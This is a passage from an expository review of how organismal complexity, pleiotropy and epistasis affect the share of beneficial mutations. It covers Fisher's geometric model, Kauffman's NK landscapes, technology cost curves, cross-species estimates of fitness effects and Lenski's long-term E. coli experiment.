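where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If all the weights are equal, CV is zero and every combination counts in full. If ten out of 100 combinations have a hundred times the weight of the rest, the effective dimension is about 12.

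Correlations between traits make the weights more unequal. In one of Martin and Lenormand's examples, an organism has 40 traits, with random positive and negative correlations in both how mutations change them and how selection acts on them. If the correlations are weak, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective dimension is 22. If they are stronger, with a standard deviation of 0.38, it is only 3.2, and increasing the number of traits to 400 would raise it to 3.4. In this model the speed of adaptation depends on the effective dimension, so the extra 360 traits would barely slow adaptation.

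That result holds only if the new traits are as strongly correlated with the old ones as the old ones are with each other. If an organism instead gained a second set of traits, with the same weights as the first but independent of it, its effective dimension would double. How much added complexity lowers the chance that a mutation helps therefore depends on what kind of traits the organism gains.

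The effective dimension is easier to estimate than the number of traits because no one has to list the traits. In a well-adapted organism with many independent traits, each mutation's harm is the sum of many small contributions, so different mutations do similar amounts of harm. With few independent traits, most mutations do little harm and a few do a lot. Martin and Lenormand therefore estimated the effective dimension as twice the square of the mutations' average effect, divided by the variance of their effects.

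Martin and Lenormand's estimates were 0.21 for *E. coli*, 0.9 to 1.8 for yeast, 2.2 to 2.5 for fruit flies and 2.6 for a nematode. These numbers are very low for organisms with thousands of genes, and they concluded that any cost of complexity is much weaker than earlier theory had suggested. But the *E. coli* estimate is below one, so it can't be a literal count of traits. It means that the effects of mutations varied more than the model allows with even one trait, so something other than the number of traits must have contributed to the variation. The estimates are safer to treat as descriptions of how unequal the effects of mutations are than as counts of anything in the organism.

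*Evolutionary adaptation proceeds through a small number of phenotypic modules*, a 2025 preprint, describes a more direct experiment that also suggests the number of traits is small. Researchers grew 774 yeast lineages in 12 drug environments. A few underlying traits, inferred from the growth data, accounted for the main differences in fitness. Most mutations affected nearly all of these traits, but fitness in any one drug depended on only some of them. The lineages had evolved under strong selection, however, so their mutations may not resemble a random sample.

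Martin and Lenormand point out that a mutation may change traits in only one module and still make traits in another module less suitable. For example, a mutation that only made an animal heavier could leave its leg bones too thin for its new weight. Counting the traits that a mutation alters would miss this kind of harm.

### Side effects that do not last

How many traits a mutation changes can also depend on the rest of the genome. For *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted 100 genes one at a time in two strains of yeast whose genomes differ by only about 0.5%. Each gene makes a transcription factor, a protein that controls the activity of other genes. The researchers then measured which other genes became more or less active.

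About 85% of the effects in the first strain did not appear in the second. To avoid counting closely linked effects many times, the researchers sorted the yeast's genes into 61 modules whose members tend to change together. A typical deletion affected 16 modules in the first strain, but three when they counted only the effects found in both strains. For instance, deleting the gene *CRZ1* changed the activity of 151 genes in 35 modules in the first strain, but only 16 of those genes, in seven modules, also responded in the second. Measurements of 184 features of cell shape showed a similar pattern.

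The shared effects were more closely related to the deleted gene's normal function. About 11% of them involved genes that the transcription factor is known to control directly, compared with 1% of the other effects, which is roughly what chance would produce. Most of the wider effects therefore look incidental.

Liu and colleagues also studied about 1,000 offspring of a cross between the two strains. Genetic variants that had arisen recently affected the activity of more genes than older variants did. The researchers suggest that natural selection gradually removes harmful side effects. Alternatively, variants with many side effects may die out sooner, so the surviving older ones had fewer from the start. Either way, pleiotropy measured in long-surviving variants probably understates the pleiotropy of new mutations. The hit rate depends on the pleiotropy of new mutations, because a side effect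 that later evolution would repair can still make a mutation harmful when it first appears.

### Widely active genes in plant adaptation

The *Arabidopsis* study that Zhang reviews found the strongest signs of positive selection in variants that affect an intermediate number of traits, which fits the prediction of Wang and colleagues. This is evidence against pleiotropy strongly holding back adaptation, because if it did, genes that affect many traits should seldom contribute to adaptation.

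In *The genetic architecture of repeated local adaptation to climate*, Whiting, Booker and colleagues (2024) compared 25 plant species, from *Arabidopsis* to the lodgepole pine, whose last common ancestor lived about 300 million years ago. Within each species, they looked for genes whose variation between populations correlated with local climate. They found this pattern repeatedly across species in 108 gene families. The families with the strongest evidence of this repetition were active in more plant tissues and had more connections to other genes in networks of gene activity. Whiting and colleagues take both as signs of higher pleiotropy and describe the result as contrary to the cost of complexity.

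The threshold for the 108 families was lenient, with an expected false discovery rate of 50%, although randomly reshuffling the data produced far fewer hits. A gene that is active in many tissues may not affect many traits that matter for fitness. The method also detects large effects more easily, so it may pick up pleiotropic genes more often simply because their effects tend to be larger.

The researchers also offer a biological explanation. When a population adapts to local conditions, migrants keep bringing in variants suited to other places. Variants with a large advantage can persist despite this flow, but those with a small advantage can be lost. If pleiotropic mutations have larger effects, local adaptation will favour them even if few are beneficial. The study recorded variants that had succeeded, not the many that failed, so its results are compatible with only a small share of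 mutations in these genes being beneficial.

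## How dependence between parts limits improvement

Biologists study dependence between parts as epistasis, where a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Sometimes only the size of the effect changes, as when a mutation helps less in an organism that is already fit. In sign epistasis, the other mutations determine whether a mutation helps or harms.

A lock and its key are an extreme example of dependence between parts. Replacing either one alone locks the owner out, but replacing both with a better lock and matching key is an improvement. Geneticists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, explain that a system can have more than one peak (a configuration that no single change improves) only if it has at least one such interaction. A search that makes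 one change at a time and keeps only improvements can't leave a peak, even if better configurations exist elsewhere.

### Kauffman's NK model

In the late 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model to study how epistasis creates traps. As Altenberg (1997) describes it in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, a system has *N* parts (*N* no longer means population size), each in state 0 or 1. Each part's contribution depends on its own state and the states of *K* other parts. The system's score is the average of these contributions.

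Each part's contribution is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each combination of the *K* + 1 states that affect it. When a part changes state, its own contribution and those of all the parts that depend on it take new values unrelated to the old ones.

Take three parts, A, B and C, and let *K* be 1. A's contribution depends on A and B, B's on B and C, and C's on C and A.

| States of A, B, C | From A | From B | From C | Score |
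|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 001 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

The best configuration is 111, but 000 is also a peak, because changing any one of its parts lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.50 or less. Switching B from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 0.17 if A and C are both 0, but raises it by 0.37 if they are both 1. A search that starts at 001 can climb either to 000 or through 011 to 111. If it always takes the largest improvement, it goes to 000 and gets stuck there.

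### From no dependence to complete dependence

If *K* is 0, each part has a better state regardless of the others, so there is one peak and no traps. In a random configuration, about half of the parts are in their worse state. A search therefore reaches the best configuration after about *N*/2 improvements, and each improvement reduces the number of helpful changes by one.

At the other extreme, *K* = *N* − 1, every part depends on every other, and any change gives the whole system a new random score. A configuration is a peak if it scores higher than all *N* neighbours that are one change away. The configuration and its neighbours are equally likely to have the highest score, so its chance of being a peak is 1/(*N* + 1). With 20 parts, there are about a million configurations and about 50,000 peaks.

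The search also gets stuck much sooner. Each improved score ranks, on average, halfway between the previous score and the top, so the number of better neighbours roughly halves each time. With 100 parts, a search typically stops after about five improvements, compared with about 50 if the parts are independent.

On average, half of all changes improve a random configuration, however many other parts each part depends on (*K*), because the old and new scores come from the same distribution. But after four improvements to a system of 100 parts, 46% of changes still help if the parts are independent, and only about 3% do if every part depends on every other.

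The geneticist Sewall Wright believed that evolution faces innumerable peaks, while Fisher thought true peaks would be rare because there are so many possible directions of change. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues conclude that both were right in a sense. As parts are added, peaks usually become a smaller share of all configurations, but their number still rises because the number of configurations grows so fast.

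### The complexity catastrophe

Kauffman noticed that the peaks also get lower. If every part depends on every other, the score at which a search gets stuck falls towards 0.5, the average of all configurations, as the system grows. He called this the complexity catastrophe. For large *K*, Altenberg gives the average height of a peak as approximately

0.5 + 0.29 × √(2 ln(*K* + 1) / (*K* + 1))

When every part depends on every other, the search reaches a score of 0.59 with 100 parts, 0.53 with 1,000 and 0.51 with 10,000. Each score is an average of many random numbers. Such averages are rarely far from 0.5, and the search tries too few configurations to find the exceptions.

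The word "catastrophe" overstates the result in one respect. The score is an average per part, and the total over all parts still rises more in a larger system. By the same formula, the total gain is about 9 points with 100 parts and 34 with 1,000, so it grows about fourfold when the number of parts grows tenfold.

The formula contains *K* but not *N*, so the catastrophe occurs only if each part depends on more others as the system grows. If *K* stays fixed, adding parts does not lower the peaks. A little dependence can raise them. With independent parts, the search ends at an average score of 0.67, because each part takes the better of two random values. If the parts form pairs and each depends on its partner, a search that always takes the largest improvement ends at about 0.70, because each pair has four combinations to choose from and the search seldom gets stuck at the second best.

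In *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model*, Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999) argue that the catastrophe follows from the model's mathematical assumptions and is not inevitable in evolution. They found that relaxing any one of these assumptions weakens the catastrophe.

The model also connects its parts without regard to performance, whereas real systems keep some connections and reject others. Altenberg simulated a genome that grew one gene at a time and kept a new gene only if it raised fitness. The resulting fitness peaks were several standard deviations above the usual scores for systems with the same connections. As fitness rose, selection increasingly favoured new genes that affected few functions. A system that grows this way can therefore avoid much of the dependence that random connections would create.

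### The same amount of dependence, arranged differently

The number of traps depends on how the connections are arranged as well as on *K*. Suppose a system has 30 parts and each part's contribution depends on itself and two others, so *K* is 2. If the parts form ten separate blocks of three, each block has two peaks on average. Any combination of block peaks is a peak of the whole system, so the whole system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 peaks on average.

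Suppose instead that two central parts affect every contribution, while each of the other 28 affects only one. Once the central parts are fixed, each of the others has a single best state. The central parts have four combinations of states, so the system has at most four peaks, even if it grows to thousands of parts.

Modules can make a system easier to improve, even though the modular system has the most traps. An engineer who knew where the blocks were could test all eight configurations of each block separately and find the best system in 80 tests. A search that changes one part at a time can't do this. The number of traps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a modular system is to improve for someone who can redesign a whole module at once.

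A small *K* does not guarantee a clear route to the top either. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues consider pairs of parts that conflict like the lock and key, whatever the state of the rest of the system. One such pair puts a quarter of all configurations out of reach of any given uphill search. In most of the usual arrangements, a large enough system with a fixed *K* of at least 1 almost certainly contains such a pair. Earlier simulations suggested the opposite because these pairs are very rare at larger *K* and the simulated systems were too small to contain them.

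*On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) studies systems in which *K* grows in proportion to *N*. Such systems have exponentially many near-best configurations that are no more alike than random ones. Close to the maximum score, no path of small changes connects these configurations without a drop in score. However, if *K* is a small enough fraction of *N*, a path that stays at a given lower score very probably exists.

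### Dependence in technologies

In 2000 Kauffman and three co-authors applied similar ideas to manufacturing by simulating a production process whose steps affect each other's costs. McNerney and colleagues simplified that model enough to solve it mathematically.

In their version, each attempt at innovation picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for the components that depend on it, *d* components in all. The change stays if the total cost of these *d* components falls. A lower total is always possible, so the design never reaches a point where no change can help. But dependence makes each attempt less likely to succeed, because high draws for some components can offset a low draw for another. The table assumes that all costs up to some maximum are equally likely.

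| Components redrawn together (*d*) | Hit rate when each costs 10% of the maximum | Hit rate when each costs 5% | Total attempts needed to halve the cost again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.06% | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 0.11% | 0.007% | 16 times as many |

Halving the costs divides the hit rate by 2^*d* and also halves the average gain from a success. Progress per attempt is therefore proportional to the cost raised to the power *d* + 1. It follows that after many attempts, *t*, the cost falls as a power law:

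cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(γ*d*))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheap version of a single component, and it equals 1 if all costs are equally likely. If γ*d* is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost, and cutting the cost to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts. If γ*d* is 3, doubling the attempts reduces the cost by only about 20%, and cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many.

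The number of components does not appear in the exponent. Adding components only lengthens the early phase, before the power law sets in.

In real designs, some components affect more components than others do. A component can improve when an attempt starts with it or with another component that affects it. The size of the smallest group in which it can improve determines how fast it improves in the long run, and the slowest component determines how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that component's smallest group the design complexity, which replaces *d* in the formula. If one component can improve only in a group of four and all the others can improve in pairs, the design complexity is four. The slow component eventually makes up most of the remaining cost, and the technology then improves in rare, large jumps.

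### How well the cost data fit

McNerney and colleagues fitted power laws to the historical costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. Across many technologies, costs typically fall by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which matches the case where γ*d* is 3.

This agreement supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. The researchers didn't measure the design complexity of the four technologies, and a value of 3 could equally come from independent components that are hard to improve (*d* = 1 and γ = 3). Cumulative production is also only a stand-in for the number of attempts. Other researchers have fitted some of the same kinds of data with exponential improvement over time.

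Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the role of dependence more directly. They compared 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. To estimate how much each technology's components interfere with each other, they took about 100 of its most cited patents and counted six words or word stems that often signal interference, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". In their version of the theory, the yearly rate of improvement is inversely proportional to the amount of interaction.

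Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The inverse of the word count had a correlation of 0.56 with the improvement rate, so it accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. In 20 random selections of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

The pattern has a plausible physical explanation. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with high-power machines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the components from each other electrically. Designers of high-power machines have to match components closely to transfer energy efficiently, and they also have to manage the heat and other side effects the machines produce.

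The word count is still an indirect measure. Aircraft had the highest count, as one might expect, but CT and MRI scanners, which are also intricate, had some of the lowest. Slow improvement might also cause a high count, because patents may mention more problems when those problems have gone unsolved for longer.

### More traits can mean fewer traps

Unlike in the NK model, dependence between parts in Fisher's model arises without the modeller adding it. Hwang, Park and Krug calculated how quickly conflicts between two random mutations become rarer in Fisher's model as traits are added.

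Suppose an organism's distance from the optimum is set so that 31% of mutations help, however many traits it has. With 10 traits, only one mutation reverses the other's effect in about 18% of pairs. With 1,000 traits, this falls to about 1.8%. Pairs in which each mutation reverses the other's effect, which are necessary for traps, fall from about 1.2% to 0.012%. These conflicts become rarer because two mutations interfere more the closer their effects on the traits are to the same or opposite directions, and in many dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

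Adding traits has a less simple effect on the number of peaks, because an organism can combine many mutations. If there are far more available mutations than traits and some combinations come close to the optimum, there are many peaks, and adding traits reduces the number. If no combination comes close, there are few peaks, and adding traits increases the number. Hwang, Park and Krug apply their formulas to the fungus *Aspergillus nidulans*, which other researchers had estimated to have about 19 traits in a rich growth medium and 35 in a poor one. They calculate that there are more peaks in the rich medium, where the fungus has fewer traits.

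These results depend on how well Fisher's model describes the way mutations combine. A study of 26 measured fitness landscapes found that the model could explain the full structure of only a minority. In some of the others, mutations reversed each other's effects far from the optimum, where the model makes this unlikely.

Having fewer traps also doesn't necessarily make improvement easier. If traits greatly outnumber the available mutations, the model's landscape is almost smooth, but nearly all of those mutations are harmful, and the organism is probably already at the only peak it can reach.

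## Whether more complex species have fewer beneficial mutations

Fisher's model predicts that, other things being equal, random mutations help less often in organisms with more traits. A direct test would compare how often mutations help in simple and complex species. Researchers can't create thousands of random mutations in people and count their descendants, so they usually infer the effects of mutations from existing genetic differences between individuals.

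### Reading fitness effects from existing variation

Biologists treat silent changes to a gene, which leave the protein it encodes unaltered, as roughly neutral. Selection removes harmful variants before they spread, so there are fewer protein-altering variants, and fewer individuals carry each one, than if these variants were neutral too. The size of the shortfall indicates how harmful new mutations tend to be.

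In *Determining the factors driving selective effects of new nonsynonymous mutations*, Huber, Kim and colleagues (2017) applied this method to 112 people from Ibadan in Nigeria and 197 lines of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from Zambia. They first used the silent variants to estimate how each population had grown, since growth also affects how common variants are. They then looked for the distribution of fitness effects that best reproduced the frequencies of the protein-altering variants.

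Beneficial mutations are the hardest part of the distribution to estimate because they are rare and the strong ones spread quickly. Among mutations that take over a population of a million, one with a 1% advantage takes about 3,000 generations to do so, while a neutral one takes about 4 million. Samples therefore rarely include a strongly beneficial mutation that is still spreading. Weakly beneficial mutations take longer to spread but are hard to tell from neutral ones.

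*Estimating the Fitness Effects of New Mutations in the Wild Yeast* (2015) found no sign of beneficial protein-altering mutations in its best-fitting model, whereas an earlier analysis of fruit flies had put their share at 1% to 2%. The method could have missed beneficial mutations in yeast, so this difference doesn't show that they are rarer in yeast than in flies.

### Two opposing predictions

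Fisher's formula gives the chance that a mutation helps at a particular distance from the optimum, but complex species may also be further from their optimum. They tend to have smaller populations, in which slightly harmful mutations more often spread through the whole population by chance. Biologists call the resulting loss of fitness drift load. A population with a large drift load has more errors to correct, so more of its new mutations should help.

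The model can combine both effects. At the point where helpful and harmful replacements balance, a population of *N* with *n* traits is at a distance of about √(*n*/2*N*) from the optimum. Putting that distance into Fisher's formula gives

P = 1 − Φ(*r*√(*N*/2))

where *r* is again the length of the mutation. The number of traits has cancelled out. Extra traits make a mutation less likely to help at a given distance, but they also leave the population further from its optimum, and the two effects offset each other exactly. If *r* is 0.01, 24% of mutations help in a population of 10,000 and 1.3% in a population of 100,000, whether the organism has ten traits or a thousand.

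This cancellation requires mutations to have the same total length in simple and complex organisms. If a mutation instead shifts each trait by the same typical amount, *r* grows as √*n* and complexity lowers the hit rate again. In the population of 10,000, going from 10 traits to 40 would then cut the hit rate from 24% to 8%.

A small population can also have a high proportion of beneficial mutations without becoming fitter. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* (Latrille, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes mutations that adapt an organism to a changed environment from those that only restore fitness lost by chance. Harmful mutations that have spread by chance reduce fitness, an effect called drift load, and this creates opportunities for later mutations to restore it. At equilibrium, new harmful mutations offset these gains and average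 fitness stays the same.

### Mutations do more harm in mammals

Huber and colleagues estimated that the average protein-altering mutation is 70 to 110 times more harmful in humans than in fruit flies. About 55% of such mutations in humans reduce fitness by more than 0.1%, compared with 5% in flies. Average harm rose from yeast to flies, mice and humans, though the mouse and yeast samples were smaller.

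The researchers compared five explanations. One was that complex organisms are better at buffering the effects of mutations, but this predicts milder effects in humans. Another was that selection mainly preserves protein stability. If so, the effect of a mutation multiplied by the population size should have the same distribution in every species, but it did not. Only Fisher's model agreed with all the results.

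*The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 11 animal species and subspecies. In mammals, 22% to 47% of protein-altering mutations reduced fitness by at least 1%, compared with no more than 5.4% in insects and birds. The table shows seven of the species.

| Species | Long-term population size | Median loss of fitness per mutation |
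|---|---|---|
| Vaquita (a small porpoise) | 6,300 | 0.034% |
| Human | 7,000 | 0.12% |
| Fin whale | 12,400 | 0.091% |
| House mouse | 208,000 | 0.11% |
| Pied flycatcher | 247,000 | 0.012% |
| Halictid bee | 280,000 | 0.012% |
| Fruit fly | 2.8 million | 0.0043% |

These population sizes are estimates from genetic diversity over long periods, so the human figure is far below the number of people alive today.

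Population size doesn't explain the whole pattern. The mouse population is about 30 times the human one, but the median mutation is almost equally harmful in both species. Mice and pied flycatchers have similar population sizes, yet the median mutation is about nine times as harmful in mice. Complexity doesn't obviously explain that gap either, since flycatchers aren't clearly simpler than mice.

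Lin and colleagues also fitted a version of Fisher's model to estimate how many traits a mutation affects and how large its effects are. The estimated number of traits was 0.17 to 0.60 in mammals and 0.49 to 4.5 in insects and birds, while the estimated effects were larger in mammals. The two estimates were strongly correlated, which the researchers warn may be an artifact of the fitting procedure. Still, the fit provides no evidence that mutations are more harmful in mammals because they disturb more traits.

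Greater harm from mutations also doesn't imply that a smaller share of them help. If every harmful mutation became ten times as harmful, that share would stay the same.

### Estimates of the share that helps

When Huber and colleagues fitted Fisher's model with beneficial mutations included, they estimated that 14% of new protein-altering mutations are beneficial in humans and 1.5% in flies. Nearly all the beneficial mutations in humans had an advantage below 0.05%. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern across 11 species and subspecies, with the estimated share of beneficial mutations falling as long-term population size rose.

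Both results agree with the drift-load prediction, but neither study counted beneficial mutations. The data mostly reflect neutral and harmful variants, and the model's estimate of the beneficial share from these data depends on the assumption that each population is at the balance point. That assumption largely builds in the conclusion that smaller populations have a larger share of beneficial mutations. In flies, including beneficial mutations did not clearly improve the fit.

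Population sizes estimated from silent variants give the model some independent support. Fitting the model to the human data gives a long-term population size of about 2,500, compared with about 7,000 from silent variants. For flies, however, the two estimates are 84 million and 2.8 million, a thirtyfold difference.

Zhen, Huber and colleagues (2021) added evidence from mutations that had already spread through a whole species, in *Greater strength of selection and higher proportion of beneficial amino acid changing mutations*. They counted protein differences between humans and chimpanzees or macaques, between mice and rats, and between two fruit fly species. They calculated how many differences neutral and harmful mutations would have produced, and attributed the excess to beneficial ones.

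The excess depends on both the share of mutations that are beneficial and the size of their advantage. A small share with large advantages fits the data about as well as a large share with small advantages, so the study could reliably estimate only their product. That product was clearly higher in humans than in mice or flies. If beneficial mutations have the same average advantage in all three species, the share must be highest in humans.

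How reliably selection favours a mutation depends on its advantage multiplied by the population size. If that product is assumed to be the same in all three species, the order changes, and fitting the data requires a lower share of beneficial mutations in humans than in mice and flies. The evidence for a higher share in humans therefore depends on how large the advantages are assumed to be, and the data can't be used to check that assumption.

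Flies had the lowest product of share and advantage but the highest proportion of beneficial mutations among those that had spread through the whole species. Zhen and colleagues estimate that proportion at 60% for the two fly species, compared with 25% for humans and chimpanzees. One reason is that flies have larger populations, in which selection removes slightly harmful mutations more efficiently, so beneficial mutations make up more of those that spread. The proportion is therefore a poor measure of how often new mutations are beneficial.

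### Generation time and ecology

Generation time could also explain the difference between humans and flies. Suppose a mutation gives an advantage of 0.1% a year in any species. That is about 2.5% per generation for humans, with 25 years per generation, and 0.01% for flies, with ten generations a year. Zhen and colleagues measured advantages per generation, so humans could have a higher product of share and advantage even if the effects per year were identical.

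Ecology may matter too, because animals with long generations may experience more environmental change per generation, which creates new ways to improve. Complex organisms may also need more beneficial mutations to reach a new optimum because each one helps less. Zhen and colleagues could not choose between these explanations.

Lin and colleagues tested whether nine characteristics of the species they studied were related to the average harm of mutations. Mutations were more harmful in animals with larger bodies or larger genomes, but harm was not significantly related to generation time. Among mammals alone, none of the nine characteristics was significantly related to average harm after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. However, they had only six mammal species and subspecies, too few to rule out a relationship. In the comparison across all the animals, mammals differed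 from insects in complexity, population size, generation time and ecology at once.

### Measuring complexity by the fitness that small populations lose

These comparisons also rank species by complexity without measuring the number of traits under selection, which is *n* in Fisher's model. Humans have more cell types and more protein interactions than flies, but neither number measures *n*.

Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, estimated *n* from drift load, which rises with the number of traits and falls with population size. For viruses, the researchers used the formula

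average fitness as a share of the maximum = (1 − 1/(2*N* − 1))^*n*

This version assumes that fitness falls exponentially with distance from the optimum. With a population of 10, an organism with 10 traits would settle at 58% of its maximum fitness, and one with 45 traits would settle at 9%. The formula gives the same answer if the traits are in separate modules, so it does not depend on one of the doubtful assumptions in Fisher's original model.

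The researchers evolved populations of ΦX174, a virus that infects *E. coli*, for 450 generations at five different population sizes. They used a chemical to raise the mutation rate so that fitness would settle sooner. They also analysed an earlier experiment on vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects animals. They estimated about 45 traits for ΦX174 and 10 for vesicular stomatitis virus. ΦX174 has a genome half as long as that of vesicular stomatitis virus, but it has 11 genes instead of five and depends on more of its host's proteins.

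The absolute numbers depend on the method. Martin and Lenormand's method gives only about one trait for vesicular stomatitis virus. Combining the estimate for ΦX174 with their figure of 0.21 for *E. coli* would make the virus more than 200 times as complex as the bacterium it infects. The estimates may be useful for comparing organisms measured by the same method, but they can't be used to rank viruses, bacteria and animals on a common scale.

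### Comparing genes within the same species

Comparing genes within one species avoids several of the problems with comparing species, because the genes share the same generation time and environment, and broadly the same population history. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, published by Burçin Yıldırım and Jennifer James in August 2026, compares both species and genes, using genomes from house mice, fruit flies and wild yeast.

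Yeast had a higher rate of adaptation than mice or flies, measured as the rate at which beneficial protein changes spread through a species, relative to neutral changes. This agrees with the cost of complexity, but with only three species, the simplest would have the highest rate a third of the time by chance.

The share of beneficial mutations neither rose nor fell steadily with complexity. It was lowest in flies and similar in mice and yeast. The share was lower where selection was more efficient. Yıldırım and James judged that efficiency by comparing variation at protein-altering and silent sites. Protein-altering sites had 10% as much variation as silent ones in flies, 15% in yeast and 16% in mice, so selection seems to remove harmful variants most efficiently in flies. Flies should therefore have the smallest drift load and the fewest errors left to correct, which is consistent with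 the drift-load prediction.

To compare genes, Yıldırım and James gave each one a constraint score, which measures how strongly selection removes changes to its protein. The score combines the frequencies of the gene's variants with a machine-learning prediction based on thousands of features, such as how active the gene is and how little it differs between related species. A single gene has too few variants to estimate its distribution of fitness effects, so they sorted the genes into four groups by constraint and estimated a distribution for each group. They repeated the analysis with 10 and 15 groups.

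No beneficial mutations were detected in the most constrained genes of any species. Among the other genes, the share of beneficial mutations tended to rise as constraint weakened. More constrained genes also tended to be more active and to have more interactions with other genes' proteins, which suggests that they affect more traits. If so, the share of beneficial mutations falls as a gene's complexity rises, as Fisher's model predicts.

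However, constraint is only an indirect measure of how many traits a gene affects. In mice, similarity between related species contributed 52% of the weight in predicting average constraint, and protein interactions contributed 2%. Leaving out the similarity measures barely changed the groups. But a gene could be highly constrained because it does one essential job rather than because it affects many traits.

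The drift-load hypothesis also predicts fewer beneficial mutations in highly constrained genes. Selection acts most efficiently on these genes, so they should be closest to their optimum and have the fewest possible improvements left. Comparing genes removes the differences between species in generation time and ecology, but it can't separate the effect of influencing more traits from the effect of being closer to the optimum.

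Yıldırım and James also tried to use the genes to rank whole species by complexity. With four groups of genes, the proportion of genes in each group did not follow the expected order. When they merged the groups into two, mice had the largest proportion of highly constrained genes and yeast had the largest proportion of weakly constrained ones. They suggest that these proportions could become a better measure of complexity than a species' reputation for being simple or complex, though three species are too few to test this.

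With 10 or 15 groups, adaptation was fastest in genes under intermediate constraint in all three species, although the pattern was unclear with four groups. The average advantage of a beneficial mutation was also largest at intermediate constraint. Weakly constrained genes had the highest proportion of beneficial mutations, but those mutations helped less on average.

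## How the supply of beneficial mutations changes as a population adapts

Laboratory populations of microbes make it easier to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of how much room for improvement is left. In a few years they can become much fitter while their surroundings and most of their genome stay the same, so a change in the share of mutations that help is probably due to their higher fitness rather than greater complexity.

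### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain, and they have now evolved for more than 75,000 generations. Each day, researchers transfer 1% of each culture to fresh medium with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations and then run out of food.

The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can later revive them, grow evolved bacteria in the same flask as the ancestor, and compare how fast each multiplies. Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of the two growth rates. On average, it had risen by about 25% after 2,000 generations, 50% after 15,000 and 70% after 50,000.

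### Fewer helpful mutations but no more harmful ones

In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) measured how the supply of mutations had changed. They inserted a piece of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of the ancestor and its descendants. An insertion usually stops a gene from working. They then grew the mutants together in the experiment's usual medium and used DNA sequencing to track which insertions became more common.

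The table shows the results for one of the 12 populations. A second population gave similar ones.

| Generation | Gain in fitness | Helpful insertions | Harmful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| 2,000 | about 25% | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| 15,000 | about 50% | 3.2% | 19.6% |

The share of mutations that were helpful fell by more than half, mostly in the first 2,000 generations, when only a few beneficial mutations had spread. In a separate comparison, 0.9% of insertions gave an advantage above 3% in the ancestor, and 0.5% did after 50,000 generations. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because they came from a different method and exclude smaller advantages.

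The harmful share of insertions stayed at about a fifth as the helpful share fell. Most of the insertions that stopped helping became neutral, or at least had effects too small to measure. Fisher's model predicts that the harmful share would rise, because in that model every mutation either helps or harms.

The insertions that helped also differed between stages. Only 5.9% of those that helped the ancestor still helped after 2,000 generations, and 17% had become harmful. About nine in ten of the insertions that helped at generation 2,000 had not helped the ancestor. Couce and colleagues suggest that many helpful insertions are redundant. If bacteria benefit from shutting down a process they don't need, losing any one of several genes may be enough, and losing another then brings no further benefit.

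Measurement error could exaggerate this turnover, because a neutral insertion that looks helpful once by chance probably will not look helpful again, but the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for noise around neutrality.

A more serious limitation is that insertions rarely make fine adjustments to a protein. Mutations that probably disable a gene made up more than half of the early beneficial mutations in Lenski's populations, but only about a quarter in the long run. The survey may therefore miss a larger share of beneficial mutations in later generations than in early ones, and so overstate the decline in the total supply.

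### Why fitness keeps rising

In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the fitness of the populations over 50,000 generations. One levels off at a ceiling about 70% above the ancestor. The other is a power law:

fitness = (1 + 0.00515 × *t*)^0.095

where *t* is the number of generations. Like the record-breaking baseline, it rises ever more slowly without reaching a ceiling. After the first few thousand generations, each further 10% of fitness requires the total number of generations to grow about 2.7-fold.

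The power law fitted better. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested it on new data from more than 1,100 competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the average fitness of nine populations rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%.

This result counts against that particular ceiling, but a curve with a much higher ceiling could look the same over 60,000 generations. Extending the power law to millions of generations doesn't give absurd predictions either, because some other bacteria already reach the predicted growth rates in ideal conditions.

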